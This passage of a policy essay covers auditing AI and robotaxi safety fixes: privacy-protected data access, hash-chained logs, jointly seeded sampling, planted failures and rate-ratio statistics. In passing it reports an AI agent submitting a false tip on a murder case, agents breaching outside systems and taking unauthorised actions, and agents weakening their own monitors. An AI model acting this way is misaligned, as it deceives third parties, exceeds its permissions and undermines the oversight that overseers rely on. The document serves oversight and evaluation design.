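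A regulator with a right to the records should work from the exact counts, since the numbers 24 and 9 alone don't identify anyone. It should add noise itself to the detailed tables it publishes, and choose ε before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer could pick a tiny ε in the name of privacy or redraw the noise until the figures looked good.

### Questions that the developer runs

No evaluator is publicly known to have received a laboratory's raw customer conversations. The nearest case is a pilot in which Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford write their own questions about how people use its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Claude answered each question for about 250,000 conversations per group. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received only the categories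 of answers and the share of conversations in each.

METR's part had the design needed to check whether a fix works. Anthropic sampled use from before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two. METR was studying how much time the models save programmers, but a regulator could study unsafe replies the same way.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks testing the privacy protection and could not identify any users from the results. The team did link one category to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users a category must contain.

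That minimum makes it harder to check fixes. The tool drops categories with too few users, so a failure that was common enough to appear before a fix could disappear from the results afterwards, and the researchers would not know whether it had become rare or had only fallen just below the minimum. The samples also left out Anthropic's business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through other companies' software. If the pharmacy chain had built its chatbot on Claude, the study would have missed all of its conversations.

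Classification errors could also hide how well a fix works. Suppose Claude checks 250,000 conversations about doses, of which 50 contain an unsafe reply, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would report about 300 failures. If a fix then halved the number of unsafe replies, Claude would report about 275, so a 50% improvement would look like 8%. Anthropic warns against using the tool's open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

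Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. The researchers could test their questions only on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Having a developer's model judge its own replies is also open to objection. Letting the evaluator read a few hundred of the model-classified conversations in a secure room would largely answer that objection.

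Under fairly generous terms, the researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic could review only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic altered or removed categories that covered about 3 to 4% of the conversations in each study, mostly ones describing how users got around Claude's safeguards. These changes are reasonable in a study of how people work, but they would remove the central evidence if the fix under review were a safeguard.

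### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Outsiders got a much larger set of conversations through a court. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission, wanted to see what ChatGPT does with journalism. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

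In its court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the whole sample anyway, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but thought it was protected well enough by the small size of the sample relative to tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the evidence.

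The judges wanted the unrelated conversations included because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers in general. Unrelated conversations are also useful for checking a fix, because a set of 2,000 conversations chosen by keyword would contain failures without showing how often they occur across all conversations, and it would miss any failure that nobody thought to search for.

Getting usable data took longer than getting the order. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that OpenAI removed so much from the conversations that Wang called it "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and remove less. Even honest redaction can ruin a sample. For example, software that deletes every number to catch telephone numbers would also delete the doses that the pharmacy chatbot recommended.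 The evaluator and the developer should therefore agree on a list of what to remove and test it on a few hundred conversations first.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing these with later logs could show whether the filter worked, but the comparison would be fair only if each set were a random sample of all conversations from its period.

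The publishers now dispute the original sample as well. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it hid and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*) and replaced millions of logs in the sample (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI denies that it violated the order to preserve evidence or misrepresented its ability to search its data (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Whoever is right, the two sides could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing at the start on a way to draw the sample that both could verify.

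### A draw that neither side can steer

A sample chosen by the developer is weak evidence, even if every conversation in it is genuine. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot had 200,000 conversations about doses in July, and 40 contained an unsafe reply. The developer hands over 10,000 conversations with no unsafe replies. A random sample of that size would also contain no failures about 13% of the time, so the evaluator can't tell whether the result is due to chance or the developer left the failures out. A random sample of 50,000 would contain about ten failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 100,000. But if the developer chose the 50,000, finding no failures would show only that July had at least 50,000 harmless conversations.

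An engineer might bias the sample by accident, for example by taking it from the database that is easiest to search, which may lack the longest conversations or those that the legal department has set aside. The following procedure protects against both deliberate and accidental bias. It uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a record and that changes if anyone alters the record.

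1. The developer lists and numbers all conversations in both periods. It gives the evaluator the total for each period and a hash of every conversation, but not the conversations themselves.
2. The developer and the evaluator each pick a long random number in secret and send each other its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. The two numbers together form the *seed* of the draw, which is random as long as one side picked honestly.
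4. A program that both sides approved in advance combines the seed with each conversation's number, hashes the result, sorts the list by hash and takes the first 25,000 conversations from each period.
5. The developer delivers redacted copies of these conversations. It may not replace any that it can't find, and the evaluator records them as missing.
6. The evaluator reads a few hundred of the originals in a secure room, checks their hashes and sees whether the redaction removed anything important.

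The developer fixes the list before anyone knows the seed, so it can't arrange the list to suit the draw, and it can't swap a conversation later without changing the hash. In step 3, however, whoever reveals last can see the seed and refuse to continue. The two sides can avoid this by using a random number from a public source, such as the one NIST publishes every minute, for a time they agree on in advance.

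Sampling from the list in step 1 cannot reveal conversations that the developer left off it. Finding them requires a separate check of whether the records are complete.

### Secure rooms and evaluators inside the company

In a secure room, evaluators read full records on the developer's machines and leave with notes and totals. This suits the small number of conversations that someone has to read in full. Two clinicians splitting 2,000 conversations, at two minutes per conversation, would each need about 33 hours, so they could finish in a week. The evaluators should bring the list of randomly drawn records, because otherwise the developer decides which records they read.

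Developers also worry about what evaluators remember. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information kept to a closed group inside METR. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the laboratories have discussed stronger measures, such as having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Watching evaluators protects secrets, but employees will probably speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room.

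Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

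Anthropic's agreement with METR later that month is close to what Amodei had proposed. METR can publish without approval and can publicly contest a redaction without revealing the redacted text. But METR is in the highest of three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

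Even METR, which has employee-level access at Anthropic, can't see customer data, according to Reuters. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes a weaker restriction, listing customer data among the things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If Reuters is right, METR could not count unsafe replies to customers before and after a fix. It could still find out how Anthropic's staff count them and whether they adjusted the detector in the same week as the fix, which a random sample of conversations would not show. A regulator would do best to combine METR's kind of access with a random sample of conversations.

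OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the agreements with four organisations. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but its assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

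That last term is better than silence, but it still filters out a lot. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about a fix, such as why engineers chose a patch over a redesign, may exist only in employees' memories. The blog points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None is designed to check a fix in customer use, either.

Who picks the evaluator matters as much as the terms. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own legislative proposal would rule out financial ties and set up a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold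 War playbook*. Assignment by a regulator would be a large improvement. But evaluators invited by a company sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Business secrets and Waymo's blank answers

Companies have legitimate secrets, but they can also label figures that outsiders need as secret. The public copy of Waymo's reply about the Santa Monica crash (investigation PE26001) is missing two exposure figures: how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. It is also missing the numbers of complaints and the list of software changes. These answers were probably redacted, but that isn't certain because no legal exemption appears next to the blanks.

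Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate per school zone trip, however much they learn about the failures. NHTSA presumably has the figures, but only as one total per car. Its request about school buses had the same shortcoming.

Stein and colleagues accept that usage data can reveal market gaps to competitors, but warn that full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. As a compromise for fixes, the regulator can publish the *rate ratio*, which is the failure rate after the fix divided by the rate before it. If failures fell from 24 to 9 and the ratio is 0.19, a competitor can work out that exposure roughly doubled, but not whether it rose from 1,000 trips to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

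The public must still trust the regulator's calculations. The case for publishing the totals is stronger when a product endangers children, and US vehicle safety law lets NHTSA release confidential information if it decides this is necessary for safety.

### Safe harbour and the airlines' example

The ChatGPT case shows why developers want a *safe harbour*, a limit on how others can use a candid record against the developer that wrote it. According to Сизов, the publishers' request for sanctions relies partly on testimony that OpenAI had already searched its own data for copyrighted journalism and built a tool to track when ChatGPT reproduced it. A company's lawyers could conclude from this that measuring its own failures is legally risky.

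US airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have dealt with this problem for decades. Airliners record speed, height and many other values throughout every flight. Under a voluntary programme, airlines analyse these recordings for risky events, such as an approach flown too fast. They remove the crew's names, and usually only a *gatekeeper*, often from the pilots' union, can trace a flight back to its crew to ask what happened. The FAA receives aggregated data, and under a 2001 rule it may not use the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

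Since 2007, many airlines have also contributed to a pooled system that the nonprofit MITRE runs for the FAA and the industry. Airlines can compare themselves with the pooled figures but can't see a competitor's. The recordings include uneventful flights, so failures can be measured against the number of flights. The FAA and the industry use the system to check whether safety measures they have adopted are working, and AI regulators have no comparable way to do this.

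The protection limits oversight. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors still had only limited access to the system. Airlines also have thousands of similar flights a day and agree on what makes a landing approach dangerous, whereas AI developers don't yet agree on how to count a bad reply.

For AI, the safe harbour should protect opinions more than facts. American patient safety law is a useful model. It lets hospitals share analyses of their mistakes in confidence but does not protect the patient's original medical record. A similar rule for the pharmacy chatbot would protect an engineer's note that the June fix probably missed some cases, but not the automatic logs, the counts or the conversation in which a customer received an unsafe dose. The customer could still use that conversation in court.

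The regulator must also be able to order another fix based on a protected note, even if it can't use the note to impose a fine. The developer should lose this protection if it deletes or alters records, or if it keeps announcing that a fix worked when it knows the fix failed.

Employees need their own protection. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to tell evaluators less, and a safe harbour that covers only the company would not remove that reason.

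## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

A random sample of the pharmacy chatbot's conversations gives a trustworthy failure rate only if the developer's list of conversations is complete and unaltered. A few lines of code can show whether anyone has changed an entry since the developer wrote it. Failures that the developer never recorded are harder to detect because they leave no such trace, so evaluators have to estimate how many are missing.

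### What a record needs to contain

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time of the failure, and time when someone noticed it | Sorts failures into before and after the fix, and shows how long they go unnoticed |
| Software version | Shows whether the fix was in place |
| Configuration, such as the system prompt and filters | Reveals changes that leave the version number the same |
| Circumstances | Lets the evaluator compare long conversations with long ones, or one city with itself |
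| How someone noticed the failure | Shows whether a change in detection could explain a fall |
| Severity | Shows whether the remaining failures are milder or worse |
| Matching exposure, from the usage log | Gives the amount of use for the same period, version and circumstances |

The incident log and the log of all conversations both need to record which version was used. Suppose the June fix cuts unsafe replies from 2 to 0.5 per 10,000 conversations about doses, but half of July's 200,000 conversations still run on the old version because the pharmacy chain is slow to update its app. The old version gives 20 unsafe replies and the new one gives 5. If neither log has the version, the evaluator sees 25 failures in 200,000 conversations, or 1.25 per 10,000, and concludes that the fix cut failures by 38% instead of 75%. If only the incident log has it, the developer might divide the new version's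 5 failures by all 200,000 conversations and announce a cut of 88%.

Robotaxi crash data are also inconsistent and incomplete. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorted 648 Waymo crashes from NHTSA's files by software version, but first had to merge version names that Waymo had typed inconsistently. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so the paper estimated about 116 million miles from Waymo's occasional public milestones and divided them among four cities by each city's share of Waymo's total mileage to date. By this estimate, Austin had about 10 crashes per million miles and Phoenix about 3. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because Waymo started in Austin years after Phoenix, so dividing recent miles by each city's share of all past mileage gives Austin too few.

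The developer must also keep the original conversation. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes federal guidance that treats the output of AI used to analyse logs as derived data, not as the authoritative record of an event. A detector's "safe" label on a reply is derived data, so an evaluator who disagrees with the label needs the reply itself. Running the chatbot again may not reproduce that reply. ExecutiveGov reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop identified this as an obstacle to investigations, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions.

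A planned standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would define the data elements of AI incident reports. NIST slides list the existing schemes examined for it, including US medical device reports, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires routine exposure figures, so the standard could easily omit them too.

### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A log is *tamper-evident* if any change to it leaves a sign. The usual method uses hashes (also called digests), which are short codes that change when the record changes.

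1. When the developer's system writes an entry, it calculates a hash from the entry together with the hash of the entry before it.
2. At a fixed time, such as every midnight, the system sends the latest hash to an outsider, for example the regulator.
3. To check the log later, the evaluator recalculates all the hashes from the first entry onward and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

A toy hash shows why this works. Suppose each entry gives a day in July and the number of tablets per day that the chatbot recommended, for a drug with a maximum dose of 8 a day. The hash multiplies the two numbers, adds the previous hash, multiplies the result by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

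| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after someone changes 12 tablets to 8 | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 14 tablets | (3 × 14 + 0) × 37 = 1,554 | 554 | Unchanged | 554 |
| 9 July, 12 tablets | (9 × 12 + 554) × 37 = 24,494 | 494 | (9 × 8 + 554) × 37 = 23,162 | 162 |
| 20 July, 16 tablets | (20 × 16 + 494) × 37 = 30,118 | 118 | (20 × 16 + 162) × 37 = 17,834 | 834 |

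The developer lodged the log's final hash, 118, with the regulator on 20 July. In September somebody changes the 12 to an 8, so that the 9 July reply no longer looks like a failure, and recalculates the later hashes to match. The altered log is internally consistent, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But its final hash is now 834, which doesn't match the 118 the regulator holds. Deleting the 9 July entry would make the final hash 338, which wouldn't match either.

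The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could quickly find an alteration that still ends in 118. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible values and is designed to make such a search impractical.

The chain protects only entries older than the last lodged hash. With weekly lodging, the developer could rewrite up to a week of entries undetected. Daily lodging shortens that period and also shows on which day the altered log first differs from the original. The usage log needs a chain too, because the developer could lower the failure rate by adding conversations that never happened as well as by deleting failures. When staff find a genuine mistake, they should add a correction as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. NHTSA does roughly the same with crash reports, giving each update a new version number under the original report's identifier.

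A log that an AI agent can write to needs stronger protection. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that agents have weakened their own monitors. He advises companies to keep records out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Fortuna (2026) writes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that most organisations track their agents' uptime and cost but not whether their logs would hold up as evidence.

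However, a hash chain cannot reveal a failure that nobody recorded. If the detector missed an unsafe reply on 14 July, the log would still end in 118, whether the chatbot actually gave three unsafe replies that month or thirty. A developer could therefore hide failures without editing its log by making its detector less sensitive.

### Comparing the log with other people's records

To find unrecorded failures, the evaluator needs records that someone else made. For the pharmacy chatbot, these might come from hospitals, poison control centres or pharmacists who corrected a dose. For an AI agent, the logs of the systems it contacted are the most useful, because the agent does not write them.

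On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.

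The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The police record therefore showed that no detective had acted on the tip, which Anthropic's transcript could hardly have shown.

That comparison started from Anthropic's record, so it tested whether a known entry was accurate. To test whether the log is complete, the evaluator must start from the outside record and look for each event in the developer's log. Suppose poison control centres have 25 records of callers who followed the chatbot's advice, and the developer's log contains 15 of those conversations. The log then holds about 60% of the failures that led to such calls. The log's share of all failures is probably different, since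 customers who ignored the advice had no reason to call.

The two sets of records must also follow comparable rules. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the crash reports that driverless car companies send to NHTSA with police reports of human drivers' crashes, and warns that the two systems capture different crashes. For example, robotaxis seemed to have more crashes while reversing, but only when the paper used towing as the criterion for counting a crash. That criterion is misleading because robotaxi operators have their own reasons to recover a car. About 42% of the apparent gap in severity arose because some of the driverless cars had nobody inside to be hurt. An evaluator who treats every mismatch between two such files as a missing report will greatly overestimate how many reports are missing.

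Some failures leave no trace outside the company. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October 2026, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. For the rest, there are probably no outside logs to compare with the company's records.

### How soon the evidence disappears

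Outside records help only until they are deleted, and the TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical retention period. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after it was sent, which would have left nine days to find it in a 90-day log. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and a 90-day log would have been deleted by then.

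A White House memorandum of May 2026 shortened the time US federal agencies must keep logs. According to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* (2026), the old rule required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, while the new one requires six months of searchable data and 12 months of retrievable data. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the memorandum described keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use as neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Twenty of 23 agencies had missed a 2023 deadline to meet the old rule's logging standards.

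The new rule also requires timestamps from synchronised clocks, which matters when comparing records from different organisations. If the clocks of a website and an AI developer differ by an hour, the evaluator may match a form submission to the wrong agent run or fail to match it.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on the views of more than 400 workshop participants. They warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They also said that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the technical records of an incident, and called for contracts with audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. For the pharmacy chain, this means agreeing in its contract, before anything goes wrong, how long the chatbot company keeps conversations and who may see them.

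MeriTalk reports that participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. One compromise is to delete the conversation and keep its time, version, label and hash, but then nobody can check whether the label was right. A better one is to keep a random sample of full conversations for longer than the rest. NIST has a plan, without deadlines, to examine logging for AI, and may update its log management guidance, which Mondaq says has had no meaningful update in two decades.

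### Planting failures to see how many get logged

When no outside record exists, the evaluator can create failures and count how many the developer's system catches. For the pharmacy chatbot, the evaluator writes 50 conversations that each contain an unsafe dose, and one trusted engineer feeds them into the live stream over several weeks. The staff who run the detector and review its alarms don't know which conversations are planted. The evaluator gives the regulator a list of the planted conversations in advance so they can later be removed from the failure count.

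If the log contains 40 of the 50 planted conversations, the estimated detection probability is 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take about 250 planted conversations.

The evaluator should repeat the test after the fix, because the developer may have changed the detector too. If the log catches 40 of 50 before the fix and 30 of 50 after it, detection has probably got worse, but the drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points. That range is too wide to correct the failure rates precisely, but the result is reason enough not to accept the raw counts.

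The 80% estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because evaluators can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Suppose a quarter of real unsafe replies spread the dose over several messages, the detector never catches these, and none of the planted conversations do this. The detector then catches 80% of the other three quarters, so the true detection probability is 60%.

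Planted failures also need to enter the system where real ones do, before anyone decides which records to search. Anthropic (2026) describes its search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had not covered, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. If an evaluator had planted failures only among the 141,000 transcripts, the scan might have caught them all, and the result would have been falsely reassuring.

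Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a small version of the same test, but a scan that catches each incident only half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

An evaluator can test a robotaxi usage log in a similar way. With police help, the evaluator could park a school bus with its signals on along Waymo's routes, film passing cars, and check how many of these encounters appear in Waymo's records. That would reveal any buses that the cars never recognised.

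### Gaps and sudden drops

An evaluator can also look for signs that the logging itself has changed, but real failures are often too rare to reveal this. If a chatbot's log normally contains ten unsafe replies a month, about 4% of ten-day periods will contain none by chance, so a week without any is weak evidence that the logging has changed.

False alarms are more useful because there are many of them. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of July's 200,000 conversations produces about 65 false alarms a day, and the daily count would rarely fall below 40 by chance. If it falls to 20 on the day the developer installs the fix, somebody has probably changed the detector. The developer may have a good reason, such as a more accurate detector, but it should then run the old and new detectors on the same conversations and report both results.

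Regulators sometimes drop requirements that make missing reports easy to spot. NHTSA used to require driverless car companies to file a report every month even when they had nothing to report, so a missing report meant that a company had failed to file. Since June 2025, companies with no reportable crashes file nothing, so the lack of a report no longer shows whether a company had none or failed to report them.

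Better equipment can distort the record in the other direction. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. If a carmaker improves its cars' data links in the same update as a safety fix, its reported crashes may rise even though the cars have become safer.

### Failures that come to light late

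Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Like slow entries in public incident databases, such delays make it look as if fewer incidents happened in the weeks just after a fix than really did.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives 20 unsafe replies every month and the fix at the end of June does nothing. People notice 40% of each month's unsafe replies by the end of that month, 70% by the end of the next, 90% a month later, and all of them a month after that.

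| Month | Unsafe replies | In the log on 30 September | In the log on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| May | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| June | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| July | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| August | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| September | 20 | 8 | 20 |

On 30 September, the log shows 60 failures in the three months before the fix and 40 in the three months after it, so a fix that had no effect appears to have cut failures by a third. By the end of December, the log no longer shows this drop.

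Waiting three months solves the problem but leaves customers at risk in the meantime. The evaluator can get an answer sooner by counting only the failures that someone noticed in the month they happened. That count is 8 in every month, before and after the fix, which correctly shows no change. This method requires the log to record when each failure happened and when someone noticed it, and it works only if people notice failures as quickly as before. If the developer hires more reviewers in July and they catch 60% of failures in the month they happen, the count rises from 8 to 12 and the useless fix looks harmful.

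If a developer searches last year's transcripts with new tools but relies on ordinary monitoring for this month's, the search adds failures only to the earlier period's count, and any fix made between the two periods looks more effective than it is. The evaluator should ask the developer to run the same search over both periods.

### When the definition of a failure changes

An accurate and complete log can still mislead if the rule for what goes into it changes. In April 2025, NHTSA amended its order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, effective 16 June. Under the earlier rule, any injury or property damage made a driverless car's crash reportable, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). For crashes not serious enough for a five-day report, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) now requires a report if the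 company expects more than $1,000 of property damage, although some crashes below that threshold still count, such as those that involve no other vehicle.

The amendment made other changes that affect the numbers. When a crash involves several companies, generally only one now has to report it, which removes many duplicates. Companies update a report only when they learn something new. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that the deadline for reporting fatal crashes went from one day to five. NHTSA also changed the data field it uses to select crashes for its charts of driverless cars.

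Suppose a robotaxi company reported 100 crashes in the three months before the amendment, and 30 of them were too minor to report under the new rule. If its cars drove just as well over the next three months, it would report 70, and a software update released in June would seem to have cut crashes by 30%.

Trends that span the rule change need the same care. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 driverless car incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and read this as an increase. They are probably right, because the new rule excluded minor crashes and many duplicates for half of 2025, which should have lowered the count. But the ratio of 1.9 probably understates how much reportable crashes grew under a constant definition, and it doesn't account for miles driven.

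An evaluator can compare crashes from before and after the rule change by counting only those that both versions cover, such as crashes in which an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. This leaves fewer crashes, so a real improvement takes longer to show. A regulator with access to the company's own log can do better by applying one definition, old or new, to every crash in both periods. Outsiders who use the public data have to join two separate files, and NHTSA gives only the month and year of each crash, so they can't use crash dates to split June 2025 at the 16th.

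The reporting duty in NHTSA's amended crash-reporting order lasts three years from the date the order was issued, so it ends in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. A renewed order may define a reportable crash differently.

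## Comparing failures before and after a fix

With complete records and one unchanged rule for counting failures, an evaluator can use simple arithmetic to tell whether the failure rate fell by more than chance would explain. To find out whether the fix caused the fall, the evaluator also needs a comparison group, such as cars that kept the old software for a while.

### The rate ratio and its margin of error

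Suppose a robotaxi company's cars met 400,000 stopped school buses in the months before a fix and illegally passed 24 of them. In the months after the fix they met 300,000 and passed 9.

1. The failure rate before the fix is 24 / 400,000, or 6 per 100,000 encounters.
2. The failure rate after it is 9 / 300,000, or 3 per 100,000.
3. The rate ratio is 3 / 6 = 0.5.
4. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/24 + 1/9) = 0.39.
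5. For the 95% interval, the evaluator divides and multiplies 0.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.39), which is 2.15. The interval runs from 0.23 to 1.08.

The best estimate is that the fix halved the failure rate, but the 95% interval runs from a 77% cut to an 8% rise. If the fix had no effect, nine or fewer of the 33 failures would fall in the second period by chance about one time in 20. That is encouraging, but the interval allows for chance rises as well as falls, so it would rule out no effect only if that probability were below about one in 40.

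The width of the interval depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on exposure. A fleet's counts of 24 failures in 4,000 encounters before the fix and 9 in 3,000 after it would give the same interval.

The formula assumes that failures happen independently. If two robotaxis usually pass the same bus one behind the other, 33 failures carry only about as much information as 16 separate events, and the interval widens to between 0.17 and 1.48. Weekly counts that vary more than chance would explain, a pattern called overdispersion, are a sign of this problem.

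The evaluator should also set the end date in advance. If a developer recalculates the interval at ten evenly spaced dates and announces success the first time it lies below 1, the chance that a useless fix passes rises from 2.5% to about 10%.

### How much use it takes

If the failure rates stayed at 6 and 3 per 100,000 encounters, another 100,000 encounters after the fix would bring the count to 12 failures in 400,000, and the top of the interval would drop to almost exactly 1. But a comparison of that size would detect a true halving only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true rate ratio of r requires roughly (1 + 1/r) × (2.8 / ln r)² failures before the fix, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for 95% confidence, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

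| True cut in the failure rate | Failures before | Failures after | Encounters needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 221 | 166 | 3.7 million |
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 820,000 |
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 340,000 |

The last column assumes a failure rate of 6 per 100,000 before the fix.

Longer monitoring after a fix cannot make up for a short record before it. With only 24 failures on record before the fix, a drop in the failure rate of less than 33% would be indistinguishable from no change, even with unlimited use afterwards. This is another reason to stop developers from deleting old logs.

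When no failures occur after the fix, the standard error formula can't be used because it divides by zero. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n encounters is about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is 3. After n encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 per 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 474,000 encounters, and if two occur, about 630,000.

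A run without failures is stronger evidence that a fix helped than that the system is now safe. If the system failed 6 times per 100,000 encounters before the fix and the fix did nothing, the chance of 100,000 encounters without a failure would be about 1 in 400. So the fix almost certainly helped, although the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. The run has to start on a date chosen without looking at the failures, such as the day the company finished installing the fix. A company that starts counting just after its last failure will always have a run without failures, which is one weakness of Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March.

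### The miles that driverless cars need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, used the same kind of calculation to estimate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Its benchmarks for human drivers were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

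| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

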